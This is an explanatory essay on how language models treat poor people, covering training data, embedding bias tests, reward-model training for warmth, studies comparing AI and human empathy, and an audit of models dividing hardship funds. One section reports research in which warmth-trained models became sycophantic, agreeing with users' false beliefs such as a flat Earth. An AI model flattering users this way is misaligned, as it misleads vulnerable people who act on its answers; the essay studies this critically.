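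Many poor people are also not on the internet. Curto and colleagues cite an estimate that 2.6 billion people have no access to it. They report that 712 million people live on less than $2.15 a day, 411 million of them in Sub-Saharan Africa. Yet only about 1 per cent of the tweets they collected came from Africa, South Asia and Oceania. Most people there don't speak English as a first language, so the figure overstates how absent they are from the internet as a whole. But English text is a large part of what the best-known models learn from.

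Poor people are probably underrepresented in training text, though this is hard to measure because web pages don't record their writers' incomes. Books, newspapers and encyclopaedia articles come mostly from people with education and time. Much of what people write because they are poor, such as an appeal against a benefits decision or a message asking a sister for a loan, never becomes public.

More text by poor people would not necessarily contain less blame. Marquis and Rosset cite British research in which people who were ashamed of being in need distanced themselves from "the poor" and blamed them. But such text could supply knowledge of circumstances. A person who has been in arrears may know that a tenant can leave a letter unopened because she already knows what it says and can do nothing about it until Thursday, while a columnist may only know that she didn't reply. Cognitive empathy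 depends on this kind of detail, and a model could have read many opinions about poverty but few such details.

### An early test with word embeddings

Before today's chatbots, researchers looked for bias in word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. Curto, Jojoa Acosta and colleagues (2022), in *Are AI systems biased against the poor?*, used three sets of embeddings that others had already computed from Google News, from Twitter, and from Wikipedia combined with news text.

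They took 262 words related to Cortina's descriptions of aporophobia, some favourable, such as "friendly", and some unfavourable, such as "contempt". For each word they measured the angle between its arrow and the arrow for "poor", and did the same for "rich". The angle θ between two arrows A and B follows from their dot product and their lengths:

cos θ = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

They then subtracted one angle from the other:

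bias indicator = (angle to "rich") − (angle to "poor")

A positive indicator means the word lies closer to "poor". In the Google News set, "substandard" was 1.505 radians from "rich" and 1.025 from "poor", so its indicator was 0.480, the highest of all. "Disgust" scored 0.210, "fear" 0.156 and "contempt" 0.057. Among the favourable words, "attractive" (−0.140) and "love" (−0.078) lay closer to "rich", while "sympathy" (0.152) lay closer to "poor".

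These scores are hard to interpret because "poor" also means "bad". The three highest went to "substandard", "dreadful" and "mediocre", which describe poor work or poor weather rather than people without money. Curto and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise caution. They also ran the test on 166 neutral words, such as plants and planets, and only four had a noticeable lean. This shows that the method doesn't find bias everywhere, but it can't separate the two meanings of "poor", since nobody would expect "Jupiter" to lie close to "bad" whichever meaning the test was picking up.

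The same ambiguity may explain a result that surprised the researchers. Words such as "inferior" leaned more strongly toward "poor" in Google News than on Twitter, while the reverse was true of words such as "insult" and "contempt". The researchers suggest that the news may express more biased beliefs than individuals do. Journalists may also use "poor" more often to mean "bad", as in "poor results".

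### Learning to continue both

Current language models compute a representation of each word from the text around it, instead of giving "poor" a single fixed vector. They can therefore treat "poor families" and "poor results" differently. They can also treat the same sentence about poor families differently depending on the surrounding text.

After the words "People on benefits should", an angry comment thread might continue with "get a job", and a charity's annual report with "have enough to live on". Pre-training adjusts the model to predict each continuation in its own context, so a model that had learned only contempt or only compassion would predict one of these texts badly. Criticism helps the model learn to predict both kinds of text, because someone who objects to an insult usually quotes it first, as Leo does.

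So the attitude a model expresses toward the poor can depend on the wording of the request and on post-training, as well as on the training data. But an attitude that rarely appears in the data will be hard to draw out.

For the same reason, one can't infer a model's attitudes by counting the opinions in its training text. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to write profiles of imaginary people. When given only a name, the models made most of these people liberals, often 80 per cent or more, far above the real share. Llama 3.1 70B favoured liberals in every generation when only the name hinted at a person's age, but it made every profile conservative when the request said that the person was a Baby Boomer. These results are about politics, not poverty, and they don't show at which stage of training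 the tendency arose, but they make it unsafe to assume that a model trained on a society's text will repeat that society's average view of the poor.

### Four models divide a budget

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) nevertheless attribute a bias to training data. In April 2026 they asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 72 items in twelve areas, from pensions to legal assistance. They told each model that it was a public policy expert and described the country's main problems. They ran each model six times per country and compared the 48 resulting budgets with approximate figures for actual European spending.

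| Area | Actual share of social spending | Average of the four models, Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 15.3% |
| Health | 25–30% | about 18.6% |
| Employment | 5–6% | about 11.2% |
| Housing and homelessness | 1–3% | about 8.7% |

The pattern for Germany was similar. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán argue that the cause must lie in the training data, not in any one company's post-training, because models from different companies all deviate from real budgets in the same direction. In their view, the models reflect public debate, since newspapers and websites discuss the housing crisis and youth unemployment more than pension contributions.

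This could be true, but the experiment offers at least three other explanations for the same pattern. One is that the request mentioned housing problems in both countries and youth unemployment in Spain, so a model could give these areas extra money even if its training data didn't favour them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the request also mentioned ageing populations, and pension allocations were still low.

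The form also affects the comparison with official figures. Those figures cover pensions, health, families, unemployment, disability and housing, which add up to nearly the whole budget. The models also had to fund education, justice and the environment, which left a smaller share for those six categories. Housing made up 7 of the form's 72 items, and dividing the money equally among all 72 would give housing 9.7 per cent and pensions 6.9 per cent. The models' average for housing is close to the first figure, and GPT-4o's 7.9 per cent for pensions in Spain is close to the second. But the models did not agree closely, as Claude gave pensions 25.6 per cent, more than three times GPT-4o's share.

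The third is post-training, which all four models had been through. Companies that train their models in similar ways may produce similar habits. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite a study by David Rozado in which post-trained models leaned left on political tests, while models without post-training gave no consistent answers. Rozado's result suggests that post-training is the main source of political leanings, although a preference for housing may have a different origin.

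Some of the statistics are also doubtful. The researchers use a test statistic that counts pairs of runs, one from each of two models. With six runs per model, there are only 36 possible pairs, so the statistic can't exceed 36, but they report values of 555 and 628. They may have treated each budget item as a separate observation, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The averages in the table don't depend on these tests.

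The deviation is also not clearly a bias against the poor. Actual spending is not a standard of fairness, and money for housing and homelessness often helps poor people, while many pensions go to people who are not poor. The researchers had predicted that the models would give too little to housing. The models gave less to the area for migrants, 2.1 per cent in Spain and 3.5 per cent in Germany, though the comparison figures have no separate entry for migration.

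A better test would use a form that matches the official categories, leave housing out of some of the requests, and include a model without post-training. Including such a model may be difficult, because a model that has only learned to continue text might add another item to a 72-item budget form instead of filling it in.

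## How are language models trained to sound empathic, and are people convinced?

If the tenant types that she can't pay her rent on Friday, a model that has only been pre-trained may continue writing as her and add that the car has broken down too. Post-training teaches the model to reply to her instead, and much of what people call its empathy comes from this stage.

Companies publish little about how they train language models to sound empathic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) note in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* that practices vary between commercial models and remain opaque.

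### From example dialogues to a reward

Developers usually start by collecting conversations with good replies and training the model to predict those replies word by word, much as it learned to predict web pages. A small number of examples can change a model's manner. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots, containing 3,667 pairs of messages, and rewrote every chatbot reply to be warmer while keeping its content. They then trained five existing models on the rewritten conversations. They measured warmth by using an older model, GPT-2, to calculate how much more likely each reply was to follow words like "The friend said" than words like "The stranger said". The warmth scores rose most during the first two passes through the examples and then levelled off.

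An example gives the model one good reply but doesn't show how much worse a different reply would have been, so developers also ask people to compare replies. A rater reads a message and two possible replies, then picks the better one. Suppose the message comes from the tenant whose employer laid her off. Reply A begins with an acknowledgment that this must be frightening, then tells her where to apply for emergency help and which papers to bring. Reply B gives only the directions.

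Nobody can rate every reply a model might write, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It gives each reply a number, r, which stands for how good the reply is. A standard way to connect these numbers to the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs:

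P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P(A over B), the probability that a rater prefers A, depends only on the gap between the two numbers. It is one half when the numbers are equal and approaches 1 as A's number rises further above B's. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the raters' actual choices.

Suppose, as an invented example, that raters prefer the warm reply to the laid-off tenant 75 per cent of the time. Under the formula, exp(−gap) is then 0.25/0.75, or one third, so the gap is ln 3, about 1.10. Suppose they see the same two replies to the tenant who lost her job because she was drinking, and prefer the warm one only 55 per cent of the time. Then exp(−gap) is 0.45/0.55, and the gap is about 0.20. The sentence about being frightened adds more than five times as much reward when the tenant was laid off, although she is presumably just as frightened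 in both cases.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because without it the model can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. If A and B were the only possible replies, and the model was equally likely to write either before this stage, the odds in favour of A, the warm reply, would end up at exp(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

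| Strength of the penalty (β) | Warm reply to the tenant who was laid off | Warm reply to the tenant who drank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 88% |

With β at 1, the model reproduces the raters' preferences. A weaker penalty exaggerates them, widening the difference between the two tenants from 20 percentage points to 30. A very weak penalty makes the model warm to nearly everyone, and the difference shrinks to 12 points. So the model does pick up the limits of the raters' sympathy, but how much they show in its replies depends on choices the developers make later.

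These figures are only an illustration, and nobody has shown that real raters favour warmth toward the two tenants in these proportions. Raters would plausibly feel less for the tenant who drank, given how Weiner's participants reacted to the drunk man on the subway. But a rater might also pick the plain reply because he thinks that passing over the drinking is less honest, or that the tenant would rather have the address and no fuss. At 55 per cent, the formula gives the same gap whether every rater was nearly indifferent or a little over half firmly wanted warmth and the rest firmly didn't. A real reward model also generalises from many thousands of comparisons instead of storing a separate number for each tenant, so it might extend the warmth it learned from one case to the other, or it might learn to score warmth lower whenever drink is mentioned.

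### Written principles and model judges

Comparisons record which replies raters preferred, but not why. Raters may well like a reply that says "my heart is breaking for you", for instance, and a reward model trained on their choices would then reward the phrase whether or not it was true of the model that wrote it. Developers who want a different result have to state what they want, and some now do this in long public documents.

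Anthropic's constitution is one of these. *Claude’s new constitution*, the post that introduced it, says it advises the model on difficult trade-offs, "like balancing honesty with compassion". Amanda Askell, who wrote most of the constitution, said in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that a chatbot may tell people things that are hard to hear as a way of caring for them, but shouldn't be harsh or mean about it. If the tenant says she plans to throw the eviction notice away and hope for the best, a model that follows this advice should tell her kindly that it is a bad plan.

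Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that some of the company's models built for specialised uses do not fully fit it. This could matter to poor people, who may have to use a specialised tool because an office has chosen it for them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has its own document, the Model Spec. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the company now trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging". These two aims can conflict, since a model could keep the tenant talking all evening when she ought to be filling in a form.

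A developer can use principles in training by having a model, instead of human raters, judge which reply fits them better. For empathy, this works only if the model can recognise a caring reply. Aakriti Kumar, Matthew Groh and their colleagues tested whether models can do this, according to the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026). Experts, hundreds of online workers without special training, and three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. They used four rating schemes, with questions such as whether the supporter had shown understanding or encouraged the other person to say more. The experts and the models each made 3,150 ratings, and the online workers made 2,844.

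Conversations have no correct empathy score, so the researchers measured how closely raters agreed. The models' ratings came close to the experts', and much closer than those of the untrained workers. Where the experts disagreed with each other, the models did worse too. A model could therefore be a better judge than a hurried, untrained rater. But it learned what good support looks like from people, and if the experts share a blind spot, a model that agrees closely with them will share it too.

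### What warmth costs in accuracy

People like to be agreed with, so training a model on their preferences can teach it to agree with users even when they are wrong, a habit researchers call *sycophancy*. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which such training made models more helpful but less accurate, because they learned to put the user's satisfaction ahead of the truth. Public complaints about sycophancy have led some companies, including OpenAI, to withdraw changes to their chatbots, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026).

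Warmth training on the 1,617 rewritten conversations gave the models no such incentive, because nobody rated their replies, but it still made them less reliable. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the published version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) compared each of the five original models with its warmth-trained version. They drew 500 questions from each of three collections, on trivia, common falsehoods and medicine, and 125 about conspiracy theories. The original models were wrong between 4 and 35 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average, with the smallest rise on trivia (4.9) and the largest on medicine (8.6).

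The gap between the warm and original models was larger for users who seemed vulnerable. It grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence in which the user said she was sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief along with the question. In one example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that he thinks it is. The warm model responds with sympathy and agrees with him, while the original model answers that the Earth is a sphere.

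Reports of the study give different figures for the rise in errors. The paper's abstract gives error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, which is more than the averages above. The Oxford press release gives "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is an increase relative to the original models' error rate. Measured that way, errors rose by about 60 per cent on average.

Several checks suggest that the warmth training itself was responsible for the reduced accuracy. When the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, the models did about as well as the originals or better. Most of the warm models still did as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from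 7.43 points to 6.99. In the 2025 version, instructing two of the models to be warm, without retraining them, also reduced accuracy, though by less and not as consistently.

Not every kind of warmth necessarily makes a model less truthful. Ibrahim and colleagues counted "validating language" as part of warmth, along with expressions of empathy, informal wording and words like "we". Learning to validate a user's feelings brings a model closer to validating her opinions. The researchers suspect that models learn to link warmth with agreement from human writing, in which people who are being warm also tend to avoid contradicting each other. If so, a developer might weaken the link by training a model on replies that both comfort the user and correct her. All five models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at doing both.

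This would matter most for users like the tenant, who is upset and may believe something false, such as that her landlord can't start eviction proceedings while her application for help is pending. A warm reply assuring her that she was right would make her feel better that evening, but she could lose the flat as a result. The test questions were not about evictions, so the size of the risk in her case is unknown.

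### Machines against doctors and crisis-line volunteers

In most studies, people don't seem to recognize at once that a language model's sympathy is hollow, at least when they read a single written reply.

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 studies that compared chatbots' and professionals' replies to questions or complaints from real patients. In 13 of them, raters judged the AI's replies significantly more empathic. The two exceptions were both in dermatology. Combining the 13 studies with usable figures, all of which used ChatGPT, gave the AI an advantage of 0.87 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. A later paper on robots, *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*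 (Howcroft, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2026), reports that raters judged the AI's reply more empathic in about 73 per cent of side-by-side comparisons. This is probably the same result in different units, because an advantage of 0.87 standard deviations implies that percentage if both sets of scores follow a bell curve.

The earliest of the 15 studies, which John Ayers and his colleagues published in 2023, shows why one should be careful with such numbers. They used 195 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors answer strangers for free. Clinicians who didn't know who had written each answer rated 45.1 per cent of ChatGPT's answers as empathic, against 4.6 per cent of the doctors'. A doctor who types a few lines between patients is not trying to be empathic, and may be quite different in person. Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be serious in six of the 15 studies and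 moderate in the rest. All but one study measured empathy without a validated questionnaire, often with a single question, and the raters were often clinicians, students or people standing in for the patients.

But patients can be just as impressed. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a more recent review, describes a study in which 64 patients rated answers to 100 questions without knowing their source. On average, they rated ChatGPT's answers 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and the physicians' answers 2.70.

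Length may explain part of the difference. In one of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT wrote both a full and a brief answer to questions for plastic surgeons. Raters found its answers more empathic overall than those of the surgeons and their staff, but the brief answers alone were not significantly more empathic. If longer replies seem more caring, ChatGPT's advantage is that it can write them without running short of time, which still helps a patient whose doctor has 40 more messages to answer.

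In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) made a fairer comparison by using people who were good at writing compassionate replies and were trying to do so. They ran four experiments with 556 participants. They wrote ten short accounts of personal experiences, half happy and half unhappy, and had a version of GPT-4 reply to each. In the first two experiments, the human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten lay writers. In the other two, they came from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. Participants read an account with one AI reply and one human reply, rated how compassionate each was from 1 to 5, and chose the better one.

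The AI outscored the human writers in all four experiments. It scored 4.08 against 3.50 for the selected lay writers in the first experiment, and 4.08 against 3.47 for the crisis-line volunteers in the third. Its lead was larger for unhappy accounts than for happy ones. In the last experiment, participants also rated how understanding, validating and caring the replies were, and the AI scored higher on all three, especially on caring.

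Only five volunteers represented the experts, and a separate comparison found their replies no more compassionate than those of the selected lay writers. The crisis line had trained them to help people over the telephone, where a pause or a change of voice can help a great deal, but here they had to write to someone who would never answer. The experiments show that a language model writes more compassionate-sounding paragraphs than these people did, but they are weaker evidence about whom someone in distress would want to talk to.

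### Does it matter who people think is speaking?

Most of the medical studies hid whether a person or a machine had written the text. Outside a study, people often know they are talking to a machine, and this might spoil the effect.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, separated the true author from the supposed one. They took 65 of Ayers's Reddit questions with the original answers from ChatGPT and from doctors. Each of 1,454 Americans read one question and one answer, and imagined being the patient. The researchers told some of them the truth about who had written the answer and told others the opposite. These are the average ratings for empathy, on a scale from 1 to 5:

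| Who wrote the answer | Participants thought it was a doctor | Participants thought it was a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

People rated answers about 0.3 points higher when they thought a doctor had written them, and about a full point higher when ChatGPT actually had. The wording mattered more than three times as much as the label, and people gave the highest ratings to ChatGPT's answers when these were labeled as a doctor's. These results call for caution because the researchers excluded over a thousand recruits, including those who couldn't say who was supposed to have written the answer. The two groups told "chatbot" ended up about half as large as the others. If all the groups started out the same size, the people who remained in those two may not be typical.

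Ruben and colleagues also looked for what in the wording explained the difference. Eleven students, who didn't know who had written the answers or that AI was involved, scored them for 13 features on a three-point scale. ChatGPT's answers had more reassurance, more acknowledgement of the patient's emotions, less judgemental language and more sense of working on the problem together. They also responded more closely to what the patient had said. The biggest difference was in how rushed the answers seemed (2.42 for the doctors, 1.11 for ChatGPT). Only the use of medical jargon did not differ significantly. A doctor with enough time could do most of what ChatGPT did here.

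Ovsyannikova and colleagues found a similar penalty for the AI label. Participants chose the AI's replies over those of crisis-line volunteers 74 per cent of the time when the replies had no labels, and still chose them 62 per cent of the time when they did. In another team's study, described by Wenger and colleagues, AI wrote all the replies, but some were labelled as AI and others as human. Readers found the replies labelled as human more empathic, but the more they suspected that the supposed writer had used AI to edit a reply, the less empathic they found it.

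These participants were mostly judging replies to somebody else, or to a patient they were asked to imagine being. In a study by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, which Ovsyannikova and colleagues summarise, people described a difficult situation of their own and then received a reply. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but when the replies were accurately labelled, people who heard from a machine felt about as well understood as those who heard from a person.

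### Higher ratings, but a preference for people

In each of these studies, the researchers decided what each person would read. But people in trouble can often choose where to seek help, as participants could in all four experiments by Wenger and colleagues.

Across four experiments, participants chose the human in 57.1, 57.8, 62.1 and 58.4 per cent of cases. Individual preferences varied widely. In the first experiment, 61 per cent of participants chose the human most of the time and 25 per cent chose the AI most of the time. Yet participants rated the AI's replies as better in all four experiments. Wenger and colleagues call this mismatch between choices and ratings the AI empathy choice paradox.

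The AI's lead varied across experiments. In the first, undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, and the AI led by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale. In the third, which used the stronger human replies from Ovsyannikova's experiments, the lead fell to 0.18 for empathy and 0.21 for feeling heard. In the fourth, 148 people described six situations from their own lives, and strangers recruited online wrote the human replies. The AI led by 0.26 on both measures.

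The AI's lead seems to shrink when the human writer is better, and perhaps also when the reader is closer to the position of the person in need. Ovsyannikova's onlookers rated the AI's replies half a point higher on a five-point scale, even when every reply was truthfully labeled. Wenger's participants, who imagined that the events had happened to them, rated the same set of replies with a much smaller gap. This comparison is only suggestive, because Wenger's participants were also students and had chosen the source themselves.

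People rate the machine higher but still choose the human. One theory is that they value empathy because it takes effort, which shows that the recipient matters. Participants did feel more cared for when they thought the responder had made an effort, but they thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, though the question makes little sense for a machine, or they may have taken a long, careful reply as a sign of effort. The preference for humans could also be part of a general reluctance to take advice from machines, which other researchers have found in matters unrelated to comfort.

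Another possibility is that the main ratings missed what people were looking for. Wenger and colleagues also asked whether participants felt connected to the responder and whether the reply felt authentic, and on these questions the AI did not reliably beat good human replies. They acknowledge that they asked few negative questions, so participants had little chance to report that a comforting reply was also a little creepy.

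### What the ratings leave out

Nearly all of this evidence concerns one written reply to one message. Someone who owes rent may write to a chatbot every night for a month, and by then "that must be so hard for you" could comfort or irritate them. Wenger and colleagues raise this question, and also ask how a machine would compare with a friend instead of a stranger. A friend has a face and a voice, remembers last year, and can bring groceries.

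Researchers in these studies also asked whether a reply seemed caring or made people feel comforted, but not whether anyone then did something that improved their situation. This matters because people who find a reply caring tend to rate it well in other ways. In Ruben's experiment, participants also trusted ChatGPT's answers more and rated the quality of their information higher, though most of them had no way of checking it. They may have been right, since the clinicians in Ayers's study preferred ChatGPT's answers in 78.6 per cent of evaluations. But the warm models in Ibrahim's experiments were more often wrong. If a caring tone makes people trust a reply, the tenant will be more likely to act on a warm model's mistakes.

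The recipient's income is usually missing as well. Ovsyannikova et al., Ruben et al. and Wenger et al. report their participants' age, sex and race, but not how much money they have. Two of Wenger's four samples consisted of students at a large American university, with an average age of 19. Some of them were no doubt poor, but we can't assume that they react like a 50-year-old who has spent the morning in a benefits office. She may prefer a machine because it can't look down on her, or she may be tired of automated replies and take another one as proof that nobody cared enough to answer her personally.

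The audience may affect how empathic an answer seems. In one study from the medical review, patients with lupus who read answers in English rated ChatGPT's 1.32 points more empathic than rheumatologists' on a scale from 0 to 10. In Chinese, the difference was 0.18 points, which could be due to chance. This research may also include poor people whom no one counted. Howcroft and colleagues note that the Reddit forums in four of the studies often attract people in "desperate" circumstances who can't easily get to a doctor. For them, the realistic alternative to a chatbot's sympathy may be no reply at all, a comparison none of the studies made.

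A more useful experiment would recruit people who are behind on their rent and give them all the same accurate advice, either from a warm chatbot, a plain chatbot or a human adviser. The researchers would record how many people had applied for emergency help by Friday and how many still had their homes three months later. The sample should include both tenants who were laid off and tenants who drank, since a model trained by raters like those in the invented example might not be equally warm to both.

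## By whose standards do language models judge the claims of poor people?

A model that writes equally warmly to both tenants might still give one of them more money. Researchers can check this with an audit study, changing one detail of a case, such as a name or the reason for a debt, to see whether the decision changes. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) does this with requests for help with rent, medical bills and education, including a case almost identical to that of the two tenants.

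### Five reasons for the same debt

Lukk wrote 15 stories of hardship by hand, after analysing about 1.3 million appeals on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe. Each story has a fixed beginning and end, and five versions of the paragraph that explains what went wrong. In one of the rent stories, the writer always faces eviction and gives one of these accounts:

- *No cause*: money has been tight lately.
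- *Structural cause*: her employer laid her off after months of weak sales.
- *Self-caused*: she quit, hoping to find something better.
- *Stigma*: her employer fired her for missing shifts because of her drinking.
- *Stigma with recovery*: the same, but she has started treatment and has been sober for over 30 days.

Lukk combined each version with names that Americans associate with men or women of four racial groups, to make 600 requests. He gave these to 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked the models to rate a single request from 1 to 5, rank several by priority, or divide $10,000 among several. The models had to answer only in numbers, and Lukk switched off or limited their step-by-step reasoning where he could.

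His main results on money come from sets of five requests that told the same story with the five different causes. An equal split would have given each person $2,000, but the models seldom split these sets equally. People with a structural cause received $469 more on average than people who had caused their own trouble. Those people received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause and no recovery. Adding recovery to the same stigmatised cause was worth $795. Both of the last two figures use stigma without recovery as their baseline, so the results can be lined up:

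| Cause of the need | Average amount compared with stigma and no recovery |
|---|---|
| Structural | $1,160 more |
| Stigma with recovery | $795 more |
| Self-caused | $691 more |

On these averages, the tenant whose employer laid her off would get $1,160 more than the tenant who drank, a difference of more than half an equal share, although both are about to lose their homes. If the second tenant had started treatment, the difference would shrink by $795, to $365. The $795 for recovery is the least certain of the three figures (95 per cent confidence interval $355 to $1,234), because one model, Grok 4.20, gave $3,508 extra for it. Without Grok, the average would be about $590.

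In all three tasks, all 14 models favoured recovery over no recovery. They also favoured the less blameworthy cause, except that Mistral Large rated structural and self-caused requests about the same when it saw them one at a time. When the models ranked five requests, recovery moved a person up by 1.31 places.

### Blame or prospects?

Weiner's theory predicts this pattern. But a grant-maker with no wish to punish anyone might also hesitate over the tenant who drinks. If she is likely to lose her next job too, paying this month's rent may only postpone the eviction. The sentence about treatment makes her seem both more responsible and more likely to keep the flat, so Lukk's main results can't show which of these the models respond to.

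In a smaller test using some of the same requests, Lukk told the models to consider either who would benefit most from the money or who most deserved it. This time each set mixed different stories, so that one person might write about a lost job and another about a broken car. The median model gave $100 extra for recovery under the original instructions, $433 extra when told to consider benefit, and $467 extra when told to consider who was most deserving. The increase under the benefit instruction could reflect the recipients' prospects, since money may well do more lasting good for someone in treatment.

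They explain the other gap less well. The median difference between structural and self-caused need rose from $165 to $280 when the models were told to consider benefit, and to $381 when they were told to consider desert. In another of Lukk's rent stories, the writer's car is beyond repair either because of an accident or because he put off having the engine checked. Either way, he can't get to work, and the money would help him about equally. A model that gives him less because he neglected the engine seems to let blame affect its estimate of benefit.

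The sums in the test also depended heavily on the set-up. With the original instructions, the gaps were much smaller in the mixed sets than in the sets that repeated one story. Part of the difference may come from comparing medians with averages, but a cause also plausibly stands out more when everything else is identical. Real hardship funds don't receive five letters that differ in only one paragraph, so the smaller gaps are probably closer to what an applicant would experience.

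A tenant may also be able to keep private why she needs help with rent. Only about 1 per cent of the 195,324 rent appeals that Lukk collected mentioned a stigmatised topic such as addiction. Many of the writers probably had nothing like that to mention, but someone who does can just write that money has been tight. A tenant cannot do this at an office that asks for a letter from her last employer.

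### Whose pattern is it?

Lukk designed the five accounts around control, one of the CARIN criteria, and scored how closely each model's decisions followed the pattern that surveys have found among Western publics. The score is the average size of four gaps between causes, measured in standard deviations. Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.33) and Claude Opus 4.6 (1.30) scored highest, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the smallest models, scored lowest (0.46). Larger models also tended to score higher than smaller ones from the same company. GPT-5.4 scored 1.06 and its "mini" version 0.70, although the two Grok models scored almost the same.

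The larger models generally followed human views about who deserves help more closely than the smaller ones did. They may have learned those views more thoroughly from human writing, or they may be better at inferring what a paragraph implies. A high score does not show that a model is fair, and Lukk worries that models punish people for stigmatised causes. Whether models should copy such judgements or correct them is a separate question.

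He also had no human baseline. Surveys suggest which tenant people would favour, but nobody asked people to divide the same $10,000, so we don't know whether they would have taken more or less from the tenant who drank than the models did. The study didn't vary social class either. Everyone in it needed money, and nobody was, for example, a dentist temporarily short of cash. One person wrote all the stories, in English and for an American setting, and newer models have since appeared.

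### Equal treatment by name

The models treated race differently from blame. When several requests were identical except for names that suggested different races, the typical model divided the money equally every time. The average gap between White claimants and the other groups was $36, and Grok 4.20 was again the clearest exception. When each name came with a different story, so that the comparison was no longer obvious, the typical model divided the money equally in only 2 per cent of cases, and the average gap rose to $121. The average gender gap rose from $25 to $102.

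Lukk suggests that the models may recognise the obvious version as a test of bias, or may have seen similar tests in training. They may also be right to split the money equally when only a name differs, but then they should do the same when the names are harder to compare. The sets that varied only the cause of need were just as obvious a comparison, yet the typical model split the money equally in 3 per cent of those cases. Developers seem to have trained models to ignore race and gender when a choice depends on them, but not to ignore whether people are to blame for their need.

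The direction of the racial gap also depended on the task. When the models rated one request at a time, they scored Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants slightly higher than White ones, by 0.05 to 0.09 points on the five-point scale. When they ranked requests side by side, Black claimants did about as well as White ones, and Asian claimants did slightly worse. An office that switched from rating requests to ranking them could therefore change which group has the advantage, though both effects were tiny.

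The models penalised blame far more consistently than they penalised any racial group. That is a safer conclusion than Lukk's, which is that the cause of need matters several times more than race. Lukk's conclusion holds if we compare the main results on causes with either race gap. But the causes were obvious in those results, and the $121 race gap comes from mixed sets. In the mixed sets, the typical gaps between causes were $165 and $100, about as large as the race gap. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the race figure counts gaps in either direction and so includes some chance variation.

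### Speaking as a member of a group

A name can indicate who is asking for help, and a developer can also tell the model who it is supposed to be. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) did this in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* to look for the intergroup empathy bias that Cikara found between rival teams. They told a model, for example, that it was a white person. They then gave it one of 6,050 short accounts that people had written about their own lives, such as one about being sad after a series of job rejections, and told it which group the writer belonged to. The model had to predict how strongly the writer had felt the emotion, usually on a scale from 0 to 100.

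The four models usually predicted stronger feelings when the writer and the assigned character belonged to the same race, nationality or religion. Hou and colleagues found that the size of the gap varied widely between models, averaging 2.11 standard deviations for the smaller of two Llama models, 1.20 for Qwen, 0.77 for Mistral and 0.13 for the larger Llama. For the smaller Llama with racial groups and the simplest instructions, the gap works out to about 27 points on the 100-point scale. The larger Llama sometimes predicted slightly weaker feelings for members of its own assigned group, especially with religion.

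The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, who worked on Ovsyannikova's and Wenger's studies of AI replies, found no such bias in informal tests of ChatGPT. This doesn't contradict Hou's results, because Inzlicht tested ChatGPT as the ordinary assistant, with no assigned race, religion or nationality, while Hou's models were playing members of particular groups. The smaller Llama's gap grew when it was given stronger instructions to stay in character. The model may have been predicting how a person of the assigned group would judge an outsider. Its lowest predictions for any pair of nationalities came when it played a Palestinian judging the feelings of an Israeli.

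Informal tests are weak evidence that a bias is absent, and Hou's task measured predictions about feelings, not concern or a decision to help. Neither covered class. Still, organisations routinely give models a role. A landlord who sets up a chatbot as "a no-nonsense property manager who is tired of excuses" may get a different reading of a tenant's fear than the same model would give without that instruction. Researchers could test this with Hou's method by replacing the racial groups with landlords and tenants, or with taxpayers and people on benefits.

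### Why poor students do better

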